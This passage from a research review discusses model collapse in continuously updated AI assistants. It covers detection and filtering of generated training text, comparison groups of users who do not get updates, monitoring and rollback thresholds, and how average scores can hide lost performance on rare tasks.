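Developers can also try to find generated text in the training data and remove it or give it less weight. This would be easier if developers built a signal, called a watermark, into text as the model generates it, but Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, note that few do. Without watermarks, developers can use detectors. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a small classifier to estimate how likely each text is to be human-written, and used its estimates to choose training examples for two small language models. They report that this prevented collapse, and improved performance when there was enough human-written text.

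*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi et al., 2026) screens whole collections of text before training. Its score measures how much the text differs from a sample written before generative AI became common, based on the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. When the threshold was set on separate clean texts, the score wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of clean documents, close to the intended 5%. A simpler threshold wrongly flagged 21% in three of the six subject areas.

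These tests were tiny, and most of the "clean" documents came from templates. In a test of removing suspicious text, the contaminated collection had not harmed the model much, so filtering could recover little accuracy. Removing the most suspicious 75% of the collection also removed two or three of the eight facts it contained.

The developer of a deployed assistant hardly needs a detector to find text the assistant wrote, because the developer has the logs. Text that a person wrote after picking up the assistant's habits or opinions is harder to handle. An accurate detector will classify it as human. A less accurate one may flag it, and the developer then loses the user's own message along with the borrowed wording. Neither result shows what the user would have written without the assistant.

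Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing whether a person or a model wrote each text. The training loss leaves out every token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9, so the model's own predictable output has less influence on the next version. In loops of six stages, with new real data at each stage, models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because in a simulation with a bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 considerably delayed the loss of spread, but at 0.80 the spread could grow without limit.

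This method filters out only part of the assistant's influence on users' writing. If half of all emails end with a stock phrase, the model gives the phrase's first word a probability of about 50%, well below the threshold, so training ignores only the later, more predictable words. People who may have learned the phrase from the assistant therefore still teach the model how often to use it.

### Users who do not get the updates

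A comparison group is the most direct way to learn what users would want without the updates. The developer randomly assigns some users to an unchanged version for months and compares their requests, writing and opinions with everyone else's. Changes in the outside world affect both groups, so a growing difference between them is evidence that the updates caused it. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a continuously updated assistant. The tests at Cursor and OpenAI compared versions by users' reactions, but users may react well either because the assistant is better or because they have grown used to it.

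The unchanged version still influences the people who use it, however. In the email model, if the frozen assistant uses the stock phrase ten percentage points more often than its users would on their own, they will end up using it 6.7 points more often than they would have without the assistant. Comparing other users with this group would measure the effect of later updates, but not the effect of having an assistant at all. To measure that, the developer would need people who don't use the assistant, and they may differ from its users in other ways.

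The number of messages needed depends on what the developer wants to detect. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a rise from 20% to 22% in the use of a phrase takes about 6,500 independent messages in each group. Detecting that a topic that comes up once in 10,000 messages has become half as common takes roughly half a million per group, and more if the same people write many of them. A service with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many, but a small company could not. The comparison group also goes without improvements, so it is hard to keep people in it for the months that a slow change may take.

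Influence can also leak between the groups, because people read each other's messages and talk to each other. If members of the comparison group pick up served users' habits as readily as they return to their own, they settle halfway between the two, and the measured difference is only half of the shift. Assigning whole companies or schools instead of individuals would reduce this, but the result would be less precise because there would be fewer independent units. Because leakage makes the groups more alike, a clear difference is stronger evidence of an effect than the lack of one is evidence against it.

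The comparison group's messages can also serve as training data. They are less independent than data from people the assistant has never influenced, but more independent than messages from users who receive every update.

### Monitoring and rollback

Xie and Hu propose managing collapse the way engineers manage a website's reliability. In every round, the developer measures rare cases, the diversity of the output and how much the model still improves with more data. Each measure has a green, amber and red range. The developer proceeds more carefully when a measure reaches amber. If it reaches red, they reduce the synthetic share, sample more varied output, add real data and finally return to the last stable version. No one has tested this plan in a running system, and Xie and Hu do not specify the thresholds.

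The method in *SIGMA* suits deployed systems because it needs only the model's answers, and its precision depends on how many answers the developer samples, not on how many the model has written. The paper defines a main measure and a cautious one, which assumes that the answers outside the sample could be as varied as possible. After 50 generations with carried-over weights, the main measure had fallen by 1,537 and the cautious one by only 2.4, so a developer who used only the cautious measure would have missed the collapse.

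High diversity can also be a bad sign. When Drayson and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own unrestricted samples, a diversity score rose from 95 to nearly 100, while a measure of similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7. A developer therefore needs to compare the model's output with human text as well as measure its diversity. If these checks use a fixed set of prompts, they will miss topics that arise later.

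Frequent updates make alarm thresholds harder to set. Suppose that each update lowers the model's score on rare tasks by 0.2 points, and an alarm sounds only if a version scores at least one point below the previous one. After 140 updates, the model will have lost 28 points without an alarm. Comparing every version with the same early baseline, as *SIGMA* does, avoids this. Frequent updates also produce more false alarms. If each measure has a 1% chance of a false alarm per release, 20 measures and 140 releases a month produce about one false alarm a day.

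Rolling back a model does not reverse the changes in its users. In the email model, suppose that users have moved by 0.2 and the developer restores a version that matches their original habits and removes the push. If the assistant keeps learning from its users at the same rate, it is again 0.12 away from those habits within five rounds. If the developer instead pauses learning for ten rounds, users return to within 0.04 of their original habits, and learning can resume from messages that show much less of the assistant's influence.

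### How average scores and small gaps mislead

In the same study, Drayson and colleagues tested SmolLM2, another small model, at a temperature of 0.9. Over nine generations of training, its accuracy at predicting the next token of real text fell only from 47.9% to 46.4%, while the diversity score of its output fell from 83 to 24. This accuracy depends mostly on common words, which the model still predicted well.

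Users' behaviour can make an average even more misleading. Suppose 95% of requests are common ones, of which an assistant solves 80%, and 5% are rare ones, of which it solves 60%. Its average is 79%. If it later solves 84% of the common requests and 10% of the rare ones, the average rises to 80.3%. If users then give up on the rare tasks, and these fall to 1% of requests, the average reaches 83.3%. A test that always includes the same number of rare tasks and reports their results separately would reveal the loss.

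As in the email model, the gap between model and users can also look healthy because both have moved. A comparison group helps distinguish the possible explanations.

| What is happening | Average score | Gap between model and users | Difference from the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant learns what users already wanted | Rises | Shrinks | Little difference in users' wishes |
| Users adopt the assistant's habits | Steady or rising | Small and steady | Grows over time |
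| The assistant loses rare tasks and users stop asking for them | Can rise | Small | Comparison users still ask for those tasks |
| The world changes and everyone's habits change with it | Steady if the model keeps up | Small | Little difference |

Even a clear difference from the comparison group does not show that the change is harmful. The accurate algorithm in Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment improved people's judgement, and that improvement would also have appeared as a difference from a comparison group. Someone still has to examine what changed and decide whether it is an improvement.
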